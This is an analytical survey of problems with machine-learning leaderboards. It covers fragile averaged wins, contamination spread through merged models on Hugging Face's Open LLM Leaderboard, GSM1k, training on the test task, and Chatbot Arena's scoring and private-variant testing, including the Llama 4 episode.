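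ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, has told reviewers in its guide that the lack of a state-of-the-art result is not by itself grounds for rejection. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) wants reviewers everywhere to adopt this rule and to stop demanding large experiments for conceptual papers. He proposes judging a paper by whether its idea predicts a visible pattern in real models. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images. If the idea behind it is right, the network's output should change smoothly as one image fades into the other, and a small laboratory can check that without getting the best score on a benchmark.

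### What a higher average shows

Most leaderboards now average many tasks, which adds another way to overstate a small gain. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, reports that the share of papers claiming state-of-the-art results in their abstracts frequently exceeds 30% at major conferences. He argues that readers take this to mean more than a higher average, and he tests three things they may assume. For models A and B, where A has the higher average, he takes the difference between their scores on each task and calculates:

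- the effect size, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and should exceed 0.2
- the win rate, which is the share of tasks on which A does better, and should exceed 60%
- the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost A its lead, and should exceed 20%

Suppose model A beats model B by ten points on three tasks and loses by two points on the other seven. A's average is 1.6 points higher, and the effect size is about 0.28, which passes. But A wins only 30% of the tasks, and removing two of the three it wins, or 20% of all the tasks, puts B ahead on average.

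Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models, or the top 14 where fewer than 20 were available. He calls a comparison fragile if it fails at least one test.

| Leaderboard | What it covers | Tasks | Fragile comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions | 57 | 39% |
| LiveBench | Language model tasks | 21 | 44% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
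| TabArena, two-way classification | Tables of data | 30 | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75% |

Across all ten leaderboards, slightly more than half of the comparisons were fragile, though on four of them fewer than half were. The two TSFM-Bench rows use the same models and data. Squaring the errors lets a few unusual datasets dominate the average. On HELM MMLU, the failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with 57. It was highest among the top ten models, which are most likely to attract claims of a new record.

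A fragile lead can still be statistically significant. On HELM MMLU, 75% of model pairs differed significantly by a standard test, but only 61% passed all three of Oh's tests. The breakdown test is also severe, because it removes the tasks that help the winner most. Oh agrees that someone whose work resembles the whole mix of tasks can reasonably choose the model with the best average. He objects to the wording, and would have authors write that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" and report its win rate, which needs no new experiments.

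Statisticians have recommended such checks for decades, but few researchers use them. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Oh blames incentives, because an author who is alone in using cautious language competes with others who still claim a record. He therefore wants conferences to put the question on their submission checklists. Medical journals did something similar with CONSORT, a list of what clinical trial reports must disclose.

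### Using rankings without trusting them

In *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), eight computer scientists, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, described how they choose language models. Three worked on language processing, two on how people use computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. One called a ranking a prior that limits the search space. Seven knew that companies could tailor a model to a fixed test. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and seven also tested models themselves. Cost was the feature they most often found missing from leaderboards, which is consistent with Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument about users' preferences.

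The paradox may be weaker than the title implies. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their choices. The clearest pattern was that all three language researchers said reviewers expected a comparison with the state of the art, while those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Reviewers had asked one participant about not using a larger model, which a university laboratory could not afford. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that the pressure comes more from a field's reviewing habits than from the leaderboards themselves.

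### Whether small gains add up

Defenders of leaderboard research reply that progress usually comes in small steps. Half-point gains from successive papers add up to a large improvement over ten years, even if no single paper was interesting.

In recommender research, a new method can improve on its predecessor and still do worse than a simple one. CVAE, a neural method from 2018, beat its 2015 predecessor, CDL, in every comparison that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made. But on one dataset of scientific articles, the first 50 recommendations included 5% of the relevant articles for CDL and 8% for CVAE, compared with over 18% for a simple method that matched similar articles. Both neural methods did better on some other data when the list was longer than 100. In a 2009 study of document search that Lipton and Steinhardt mention, Armstrong and colleagues found a long series of improvements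 over the same weak baselines that never added up to a meaningful gain.

The language model results partly support the defenders. The LSTM's perplexity fell from 78.4 to 58.3 with almost no change to the basic design. Part of the improvement came from techniques that other researchers had published separately. When Melis and colleagues removed one of them, sharing weights between the model's input and output, perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2. Removing another, a form of dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), raised it to 64.5. Liao and colleagues describe a set of small training tricks that raised an older ImageNet network's accuracy by four points, past supposedly better designs. Small gains did add up in these cases, but mostly in training techniques that any design could use, so papers that credited the design misdirected other researchers.

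The other common defence is that scores are fairer than reviewers' taste. They were fairer in DARPA's speech contests, where every system had a team trying to make it win. In an ordinary paper, however, the authors choose the data, the metric and the baseline, and nobody is trying to make the old method win. Recommender researchers had more than 20 public datasets and used most of them in only one or two papers. Their phantom progress therefore came partly from too little common testing.

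This strengthens the case for organised contests over comparisons that authors run themselves. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue for such contests for evaluating generative AI, where there is often no single right answer. A contest gives every entrant a reason to tune its own method, but some entrants can spend more on tuning than others. It also ranks whole systems without showing which part made the difference. Melis and colleagues suggest separate leagues with fixed computing budgets, so that a rich laboratory could not win simply by trying more settings.

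## The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and merged models, 2023 to 2025

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where people share AI models and datasets. In 2023, one of its teams tried to compare several published language models and found it nearly impossible. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that developers had published scores without the code to reproduce them, mostly using whatever prompts and settings suited their own model. The team therefore built the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face tested every model itself with the same software and the same questions in the same order.

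Anyone could submit a model whose weights were on the Hub. Hugging Face tested the models on spare capacity in its research cluster, at first in the order they were submitted. By June 2024 it had evaluated about 7,400 models. More than 2 million people had visited the leaderboard in ten months, and about 300,000 a month were submitting models or joining its discussions.

The first version averaged a model's raw scores on six tests, listed in *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard*. ARC has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects. In HellaSwag, the model predicts how a described situation continues, and in WinoGrande it identifies what a pronoun refers to. TruthfulQA has questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and GSM8K has school math problems. All the questions and answers were public, so developers could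 score a model themselves before submitting it.

### How merging works

Model merging makes a new model by combining the weights of existing ones, without further training. If two models have the same design, software can combine each weight in one with the matching weight in the other. Many merges on the leaderboard came from Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion weights that people had fine-tuned in hundreds of ways.

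The simplest method is a weighted average:

merged weight = (1 − t) · a + t · b,

where a and b are the corresponding weights of the two models and t is a number between 0 and 1. If t is 0.5, both models count equally. Averaging two networks that developers had trained separately from scratch would usually ruin both, because the same position in the list does a different job in each. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so two descendants of Mistral 7B still use them in much the same way.

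In late 2023 a second method became popular. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, treats each list of weights as an arrow and turns one arrow gradually towards the other:

slerp(a, b, t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b,

where a and b are now whole lists and θ is the angle between them.

Suppose two models have only two weights each, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 90 degrees. Their halfway average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. SLERP multiplies each vector by sin 45° / sin 90°, or 0.71, and adds the results to get (0.71, 0.71), which has the same direction as the average but length 1. At t = 0.25, the directions also differ. The average is (0.75, 0.25), about 18 degrees from a, while SLERP gives (0.92, 0.38), which is 22.5 degrees from a, a quarter of the angle between a and b.

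SLERP is attractive because it doesn't shrink the weights, but plain averaging barely shrinks them either when the models are closely related. If two weight vectors are 10 degrees apart, their average is only 0.4% shorter than the originals. Much of the credit given to SLERP is therefore probably due to merging in general.

### Merging as a search over the test set

A merge takes only arithmetic on two files, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes, while fine-tuning requires training data and expensive processors. Somebody with 20 fine-tuned models can form 190 pairs, and trying five values of t for each pair gives 950 new models. They can then score the new models on the six public tests, keep the best, and merge those in another round.

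This is hill-climbing on the test set, and it risks the adaptive overfitting that researchers had looked for on ImageNet. Anyone who merges two models from the top of the leaderboard and uploads the result carries out one step of the same search, even without running all 950 merges or testing anything themselves.

Chance alone would not have raised the merged models' scores much. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 1.2 points. Averaging six tests reduces the standard error of the overall score to roughly half a point. The best of 1,000 equally good merges would then score about 1.6 points above its true level, or less if the merges' errors were correlated.

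Users reported much larger discrepancies. In gate369's discussion *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, a hobbyist called Phil337 wrote that one unmerged Mistral model scoring 66.7 performed about as well as merges scoring around 76, and that hundreds of Mistral merges ranked above larger models that were clearly better. These were one person's impressions from private tests, but luck would not explain a gap of nine points.

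### The Marcoroni case

The users' main suspect was contamination. In early 2024 rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, described how it might have spread from a model called Marcoroni-7B-v3. The discussion below the post allows a partial family tree:

1. una-cybertron-7b-v2, a fine-tuned model with seven billion weights.
2. MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, a merge that included a version of it.
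3. Marcoroni-7B-v3, which a group called AIDC-ai-business made by training that merge further on pairs of better and worse answers.
4. Marcoro14-7B-slerp, which combined Marcoroni with another merge.
5. A further fine-tuned version of Marcoro14, from the company Argilla.
6. Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B, which descended from Argilla's version.

Maxime Labonne, who made several of these models, had also written popular course materials on building language models, which led many people to build on his work. One participant looked through the best-scoring seven-billion-parameter models and found that most were merges of models under suspicion. He compared the result to "a Kaggle leaderboard with a leaked test set."

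Nobody in the discussion proved that Marcoroni was contaminated. Users elsewhere had raised suspicions about GSM8K, the maintainers had flagged a later relative of una-cybertron, and Marcoroni's makers had deleted it from the Hub. Another user pointed out that the maintainers had never flagged una-cybertron-7b-v2 itself, and rishiraj corrected the post. Participants also reported contamination in widely used fine-tuning datasets, so some of the descendants could have learned test questions from those datasets rather than from their parent models.

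If an ancestor had memorised test answers, its descendants could plausibly inherit some of them. Averaging weakens an answer that only one parent memorised but may not erase it, and it may barely weaken an answer that both memorised. Phil337 suggested that each model contains a little contamination and that merging adds it up. That would explain scores that kept rising over several generations without matching gains in ability, but he offered it as a theory and nobody there tested it.

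Labonne said he was embarrassed to have spread contaminated models and that the maintainers should flag all of them, including his own, though he thought the merges seemed better than the uncontaminated models. The maker of una-cybertron, fblgit, objected that to be fair, the maintainers would have to flag the whole top 50. He argued that some of the improvement was real, because leaked GSM8K questions could not raise an ARC score by two points, and that Hugging Face should replace GSM8K instead of flagging models. The ARC argument is reasonable, but ARC scores could also have risen because people used them to choose which models to merge.

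### What flagging did

The maintainers had flagged and removed several contaminated models by then. But Clémentine Fourrier, the lead maintainer, explained that they usually did not flag a model after its makers deleted it, because it no longer appeared on the leaderboard. So Marcoroni disappeared without a warning label, and the models derived from it stayed on the leaderboard. The maintainers had to investigate each report by hand, which delayed other work, and they had no way to make people declare a model's parents or training data.

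Voluntary withdrawal did not work well either. In the request *Temporary removal of models for investigation*, the developer yam-peleg asked the maintainers to suspend the scores of his own top-ranked models until somebody had checked them for contamination. The maintainers agreed and asked him for links to the submission files, but the request later lapsed for inactivity. Another user then asked whether the models were safe, because people had already used them in new merges.

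Some developers wanted merged models taken off the main table. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 complained that people quickly merged models others had carefully trained and overtook them. The maintainers declined to create a second table because some merges were of high quality. They added a "merge" tag, which depended on developers' honesty, and later hid tagged models by default. This annoyed gate369, who had reached first place several times with models that most visitors would no longer see.

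Fourrier gave two reasons for hiding merged models. It was almost impossible to know what data a model contained if it was a merge of merges of deleted models. Also, after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, a model's test results often did not carry over to real use.

### GSM1k

The maintainers based their second reason on observation. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) provides better, experimental evidence of how far GSM8K scores had diverged from ability. The team, at the data company Scale AI, used the approach that Recht and colleagues had applied to ImageNet. They paid workers about $180,000 in total to write a new test, GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K and without help from language models. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 remained after the checks and the matching to GSM8K.

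Zhang and colleagues tried to make the new problems as difficult as the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier. If a model scores lower on the new test, harder problems are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

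| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

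The standard errors of these changes are mostly between one and two points, so the last four are consistent with no change. Scores fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size and version, while those of the best models of the time fell little or not at all. Even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which it could not have done by memorisation alone.

Contamination seems to be only part of the cause. A model trained on the GSM8K questions should assign unusually high probability to their exact wording. Zhang and colleagues measured this probability and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd was an exception, with a large drop but a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or a reward model used in its training may have passed on information about the solutions.

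The figures for individual models also depend on the prompt. With different worked examples and answer phrasing, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop from GSM8K to GSM1k shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. One DeepSeek mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative. It scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the alternative. The pattern across model families is more reliable because it held under both prompts.

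Zhang and colleagues report that many lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems. They did not single out merges, and their results include none of Marcoroni's named descendants. An eight-point loss on GSM8K would lower the six-test average by 1.3 points, far less than the discrepancy Phil337 described. It would still have mattered on a leaderboard where, by his account, people uploaded new versions within days to gain a fraction of a point.

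### Training for the test task

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test questions if its developers train it on the same type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. To measure its effect, they studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, all pretrained but not yet given the fine-tuning that produces a chatbot.

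They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to pretraining data. To compare the groups fairly, they estimated accuracy with the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power that went into pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

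Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

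A further experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. On ARC and HellaSwag, the leaderboard's software measured the probability a model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. The newer models had almost no advantage with this scoring. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the other method cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and had not necessarily gained knowledge.

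This effect was larger than most of the drops on GSM1k, and it concerned ordinary base models from well-known developers. The higher scores can still be useful to someone who wants a model that handles multiple-choice questions without extra training, but they make comparisons of base models misleading for anyone who plans to fine-tune them, as most users of base models do. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models before the adjustment, but afterwards all three families improved with computing power at about the same rate.

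### The case for merging

This evidence doesn't count against merging as a technique. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues described "model soups" in 2022, nearly two years before the Marcoroni dispute. They fine-tuned one pretrained model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single version. This method resembles the blend that won the Netflix Prize, but the user has only one model to run.

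One recipe for averaging versions of a model, the greedy soup, starts with the best single version and adds another only if the average does at least as well on data outside the test set. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to choose how to combine models. It merged a Japanese language model with English models trained for mathematics, and the resulting model could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Sakana AI also kept the questions that guided the search separate from those in the final test.

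On the leaderboard, the same public questions guided the search for merges and supplied the final score, so people could not tell a good merge from one that suited the six tests. A private set of questions would have let the maintainers keep merges in the main table and see which ones still scored well on questions their makers had not seen. Several users proposed one, and Fourrier mentioned in a reply to gate369 that private and rotating tests were under study.

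### The second version

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on the leaderboard. It said that models had reached human scores on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, that some fine-tuning datasets included material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and that some tests were faulty. On GSM8K, for example, the software stopped reading an answer at the first colon, which gave several capable models a score of zero.

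| New test | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions with ten options instead of four |
| GPQA | Answer science questions at PhD level |
| MuSR | Solve puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from school mathematics competitions |
| IFEval | Follow exact instructions, such as including a certain word |
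| BBH | Complete 23 varied tasks, such as detecting sarcasm |

The maintainers also rescaled each score before averaging, so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 100. Suppose model A scores 0 on a test with open answers and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing gives 50 on the second test, so A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40, which is below guessing, becomes 0. The scores on the first test don't change, so B now has the higher average, 5 to 2.

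Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with an average of 43.0, and Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct was second with 36.7. Five of the first version's top ten kept fairly stable positions.

The maintainers introduced a list of recommended models and let users vote on which to test next. *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version of their announcement, says that some leading models had gone through more than 20 steps of fine-tuning or merging. It suggests that selecting models for further fine-tuning or merging based on their benchmark scores raises those scores without making the resulting models more useful in practice, but says this needs more research.

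The leaderboard switched to new tests, but developers still had the same incentive to chase high scores. Access to GPQA's questions was restricted, but developers could download the other tests and train models on them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that training for the test task also affected scores on five of the six new tests.

The new scoring software also had faults. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because the software had rejected correct answers on the MATH test for their formatting. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

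### Retirement and Community Evals

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard a month later, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. In a post on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" without naming a specific cause. He recommended Chatbot Arena and several specialised leaderboards, and argued that sharing the work of evaluation was more sustainable than relying on one company for all of it. An independent developer replied that people like him now had nowhere to compare their models with the official figures. Large companies could publish their own results, but small developers had depended on Hugging Face's free testing.

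In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a replacement system for reporting benchmark scores. Its *Community Evals* (2026) notes that top scores had passed 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, while some models with excellent scores still could not reliably browse the web or write production code. Under the new system, the owners of a benchmark dataset can host a leaderboard on its page. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), they add a file specifying how to run the test, and the Hub collects results from the pages of individual models. Developers store their scores on those pages, other users can propose additions, and a badge marks verified results.

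In October 2026 the AI developer VIDRAFT checked 1,108 results on 44 of these leaderboards and found none with the verified mark, as Blanco (2026) reports in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*. A result earns the mark only if the test ran on Hugging Face's own computers with approved software. VIDRAFT's criticism included its own models, which held first place on 11 of the leaderboards. Its lead on MMLU-Pro was 0.12 points, less than the standard error of about 0.42. Its listed score of 100 on AIME 2026, a mathematics test, came from taking the majority answer of 16 attempts, while single attempts averaged 98.75. Sixteen of the 33 other first-place results had no notes on how they were measured, so readers could not tell whether those scores came from one attempt or many.

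## Chatbot Arena and private testing, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena was one of the leaderboards burtenshaw recommended when Hugging Face closed its own. Visitors to the free website type whatever they like, read answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed list of questions for developers to download. The research group LMSYS opened the site in spring 2023 and introduced it a week later in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The site later changed its name to LMArena, and then to Arena.

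The site chooses which two models answer and reveals their names only after the visitor votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A visitor who can't decide may continue the conversation before voting. The site discards conversations that mention a model or company by name.

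Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask voters to compare answers because thousands of strangers would not grade single answers by the same standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with expert judgements. New questions every day make contamination harder, and people can ask for things with no single right answer, such as a poem. But nobody tells voters what to look for, so a vote may reward accuracy, a friendly tone or a tidy layout.

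### From votes to scores

A plain win percentage would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives every chatbot a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two chatbots. Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. To get the published scores, the Arena stretches these strengths onto the scale that chess players use. If A leads B by d points on that scale, the formula becomes

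P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A chatbot with a 50-point lead should win 57 out of 100 votes against the lower-ranked one, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) is 0.57. A 100-point lead means 64 wins, and a 10-point lead means only 51.

The method can also compare chatbots that have not been matched directly. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C, each result corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. The method therefore places A about 141 points above C and predicts that A would win 69% of the votes between them.

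The Arena first used Elo, the rating system used in chess, which gives recent games more weight because players improve. In December 2023, it said it would switch to Bradley-Terry scores, which ignore the order of the votes, because most chatbots stay the same after release. The Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

The same announcement reported a gap of almost 50 points between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which was consistent with some users' complaints that an update had made the model worse. The Arena's team was cautious about the result because the March version had left the site in June, so the voters might have changed since then, and it had never been compared with the newest models. The team therefore brought it back, and it was still performing well after 1,000 new votes.

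Chiang and colleagues also designed a ranking that allows for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

### The Llama 4 case

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released.

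The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to suit human preferences, and the Arena promised to update its own policies.

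Meta's spokesperson said the company often tries several variants and had optimised this one for conversation, AINews reported. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test sets. He said results were uneven elsewhere because services were still getting the new models to run properly. *Llama 4*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, said Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the model behind its main result. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview.

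The score of 1417 was probably a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental model. It misled people because they took it as a score for the model they could use. Formatting explains at most part of the difference. The Arena's optional "style control" adjusts scores for the length and layout of answers, and turning it on moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth. But the adjustment may miss other things that please voters, such as a cheerful tone. The fall to 32nd place may also have been smaller than it sounds, because many models had almost the same score, according to The Decoder.

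### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the Llama 4 case was part of a wider practice. The paper examined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the inquiry when one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

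Developers could test unreleased models on the Arena under code names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random battles and asked the anonymous models who had made them. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 models to Meta, all tested in March before the Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. They attributed 16 more to Meta on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. Models sometimes misidentify their makers, so the counts are approximate.

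A developer could release only its best variant and leave the scores of the others off the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues suspect that this practice began before the period their data cover. Google's Gemini reached first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to an OpenAI model on 20 November, and regained it a day later with a new version. A company can hardly develop a new model in a week, but it could have been testing several at once.

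LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the count of 27. It rejects the charge that the policy was secret, because the Arena had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. It adds that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. By the Arena's count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models. However, LMArena promised to say explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants, which smaller developers could easily have missed because the rules did not spell it out.

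The Arena allowed many submissions, whereas the organisers of the ImageNet contest barred Baidu for a year over extra submissions. The important question is therefore how much a developer gains from making many submissions to the Arena.

### Luck and selection among variants

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain by drawing scores from a bell curve and keeping the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena correctly objected that the result depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily and that the simulation used no Arena data. The best of 10 draws should be 1.54 standard deviations above average, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of 65 points. The best of 20 should be 1.87 above, so a 50-point gain requires only 27 points. The simulation doesn't show which standard deviation,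 if either, is realistic.

LMArena gives its own estimate, a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is easy to check for variants that are all equally good. If a model wins about half its votes and its opponents' scores are well known, the standard error of its score is roughly

347 / √n points,

where n is the number of votes. With 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points. The best of fifty equal models should appear 2.25 standard errors too good, as with the fifty digit readers, which gives 14 points. Ties reduce the noise, and if a third of the votes were ties the gain would be about 12. LMArena's figure is therefore about right for luck alone, and a lead of 11 points raises the win rate only from 50% to 51.6%.

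This kind of luck also fades as people cast new votes. If the Arena adds 3,000 fresh votes to the 3,000 from testing, the expected bonus from luck halves. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. If a developer tested 10 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each, the best one's score would still be about 12 points too high, and it would not be marked as provisional.

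Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real Arena, submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. Singh and colleagues' own intervals support this. They extend about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the gap, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. The experiment still shows that noise of this size can move a model several places, so it matters which score a developer chooses to publish.

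They then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real. A developer's variants usually differ in quality, and picking the best one then brings a gain that persists as new votes come in.

Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of s points and the noise in each measured score has a standard error of e. The winner's expected lead over the average variant is

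m · √(s² + e²),

where m is the multiple for the number of variants, about 2.0 for 27. A share s² / (s² + e²) of the lead is real, and the rest is luck. The table applies this to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, leaving out ties.

| True spread between variants (s) | Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
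| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 40 points | 81 | 79 | 2 |

When the variants differ more, the winner's lead is larger and less of it is due to luck. Nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 variants differed. The gap between Cohere's two versions would be unremarkable if the true spread were 20 or 30 points, but one pair is very little evidence of the spread.

LMArena argues that a real gain is a good thing, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is partly right, but the gain is in the ability to win Arena votes, and a developer who keeps whichever of 27 variants wins most is optimizing for those votes. The experimental Llama 4 shows how far such a model can differ from the one a company chooses to release. A rival that enters only one model also misses the gain. Singh and colleagues' claim that the contest is uneven therefore still holds, even without their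 100-point figure, which does not stand up.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that the Arena publish the score of every variant tested and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena's list of planned changes included neither measure.

### Who receives the data

In each battle, Chatbot Arena sends a visitor's question to two models, and a company that runs its own model can keep the questions that model receives. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles its models had been in.

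| Recipient | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All developers of proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9%, and that the 8.8% figure excluded models such as Llama and Google's Gemma. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones. Their two shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The dispute does not affect the estimate that two companies received about 40% of the data.

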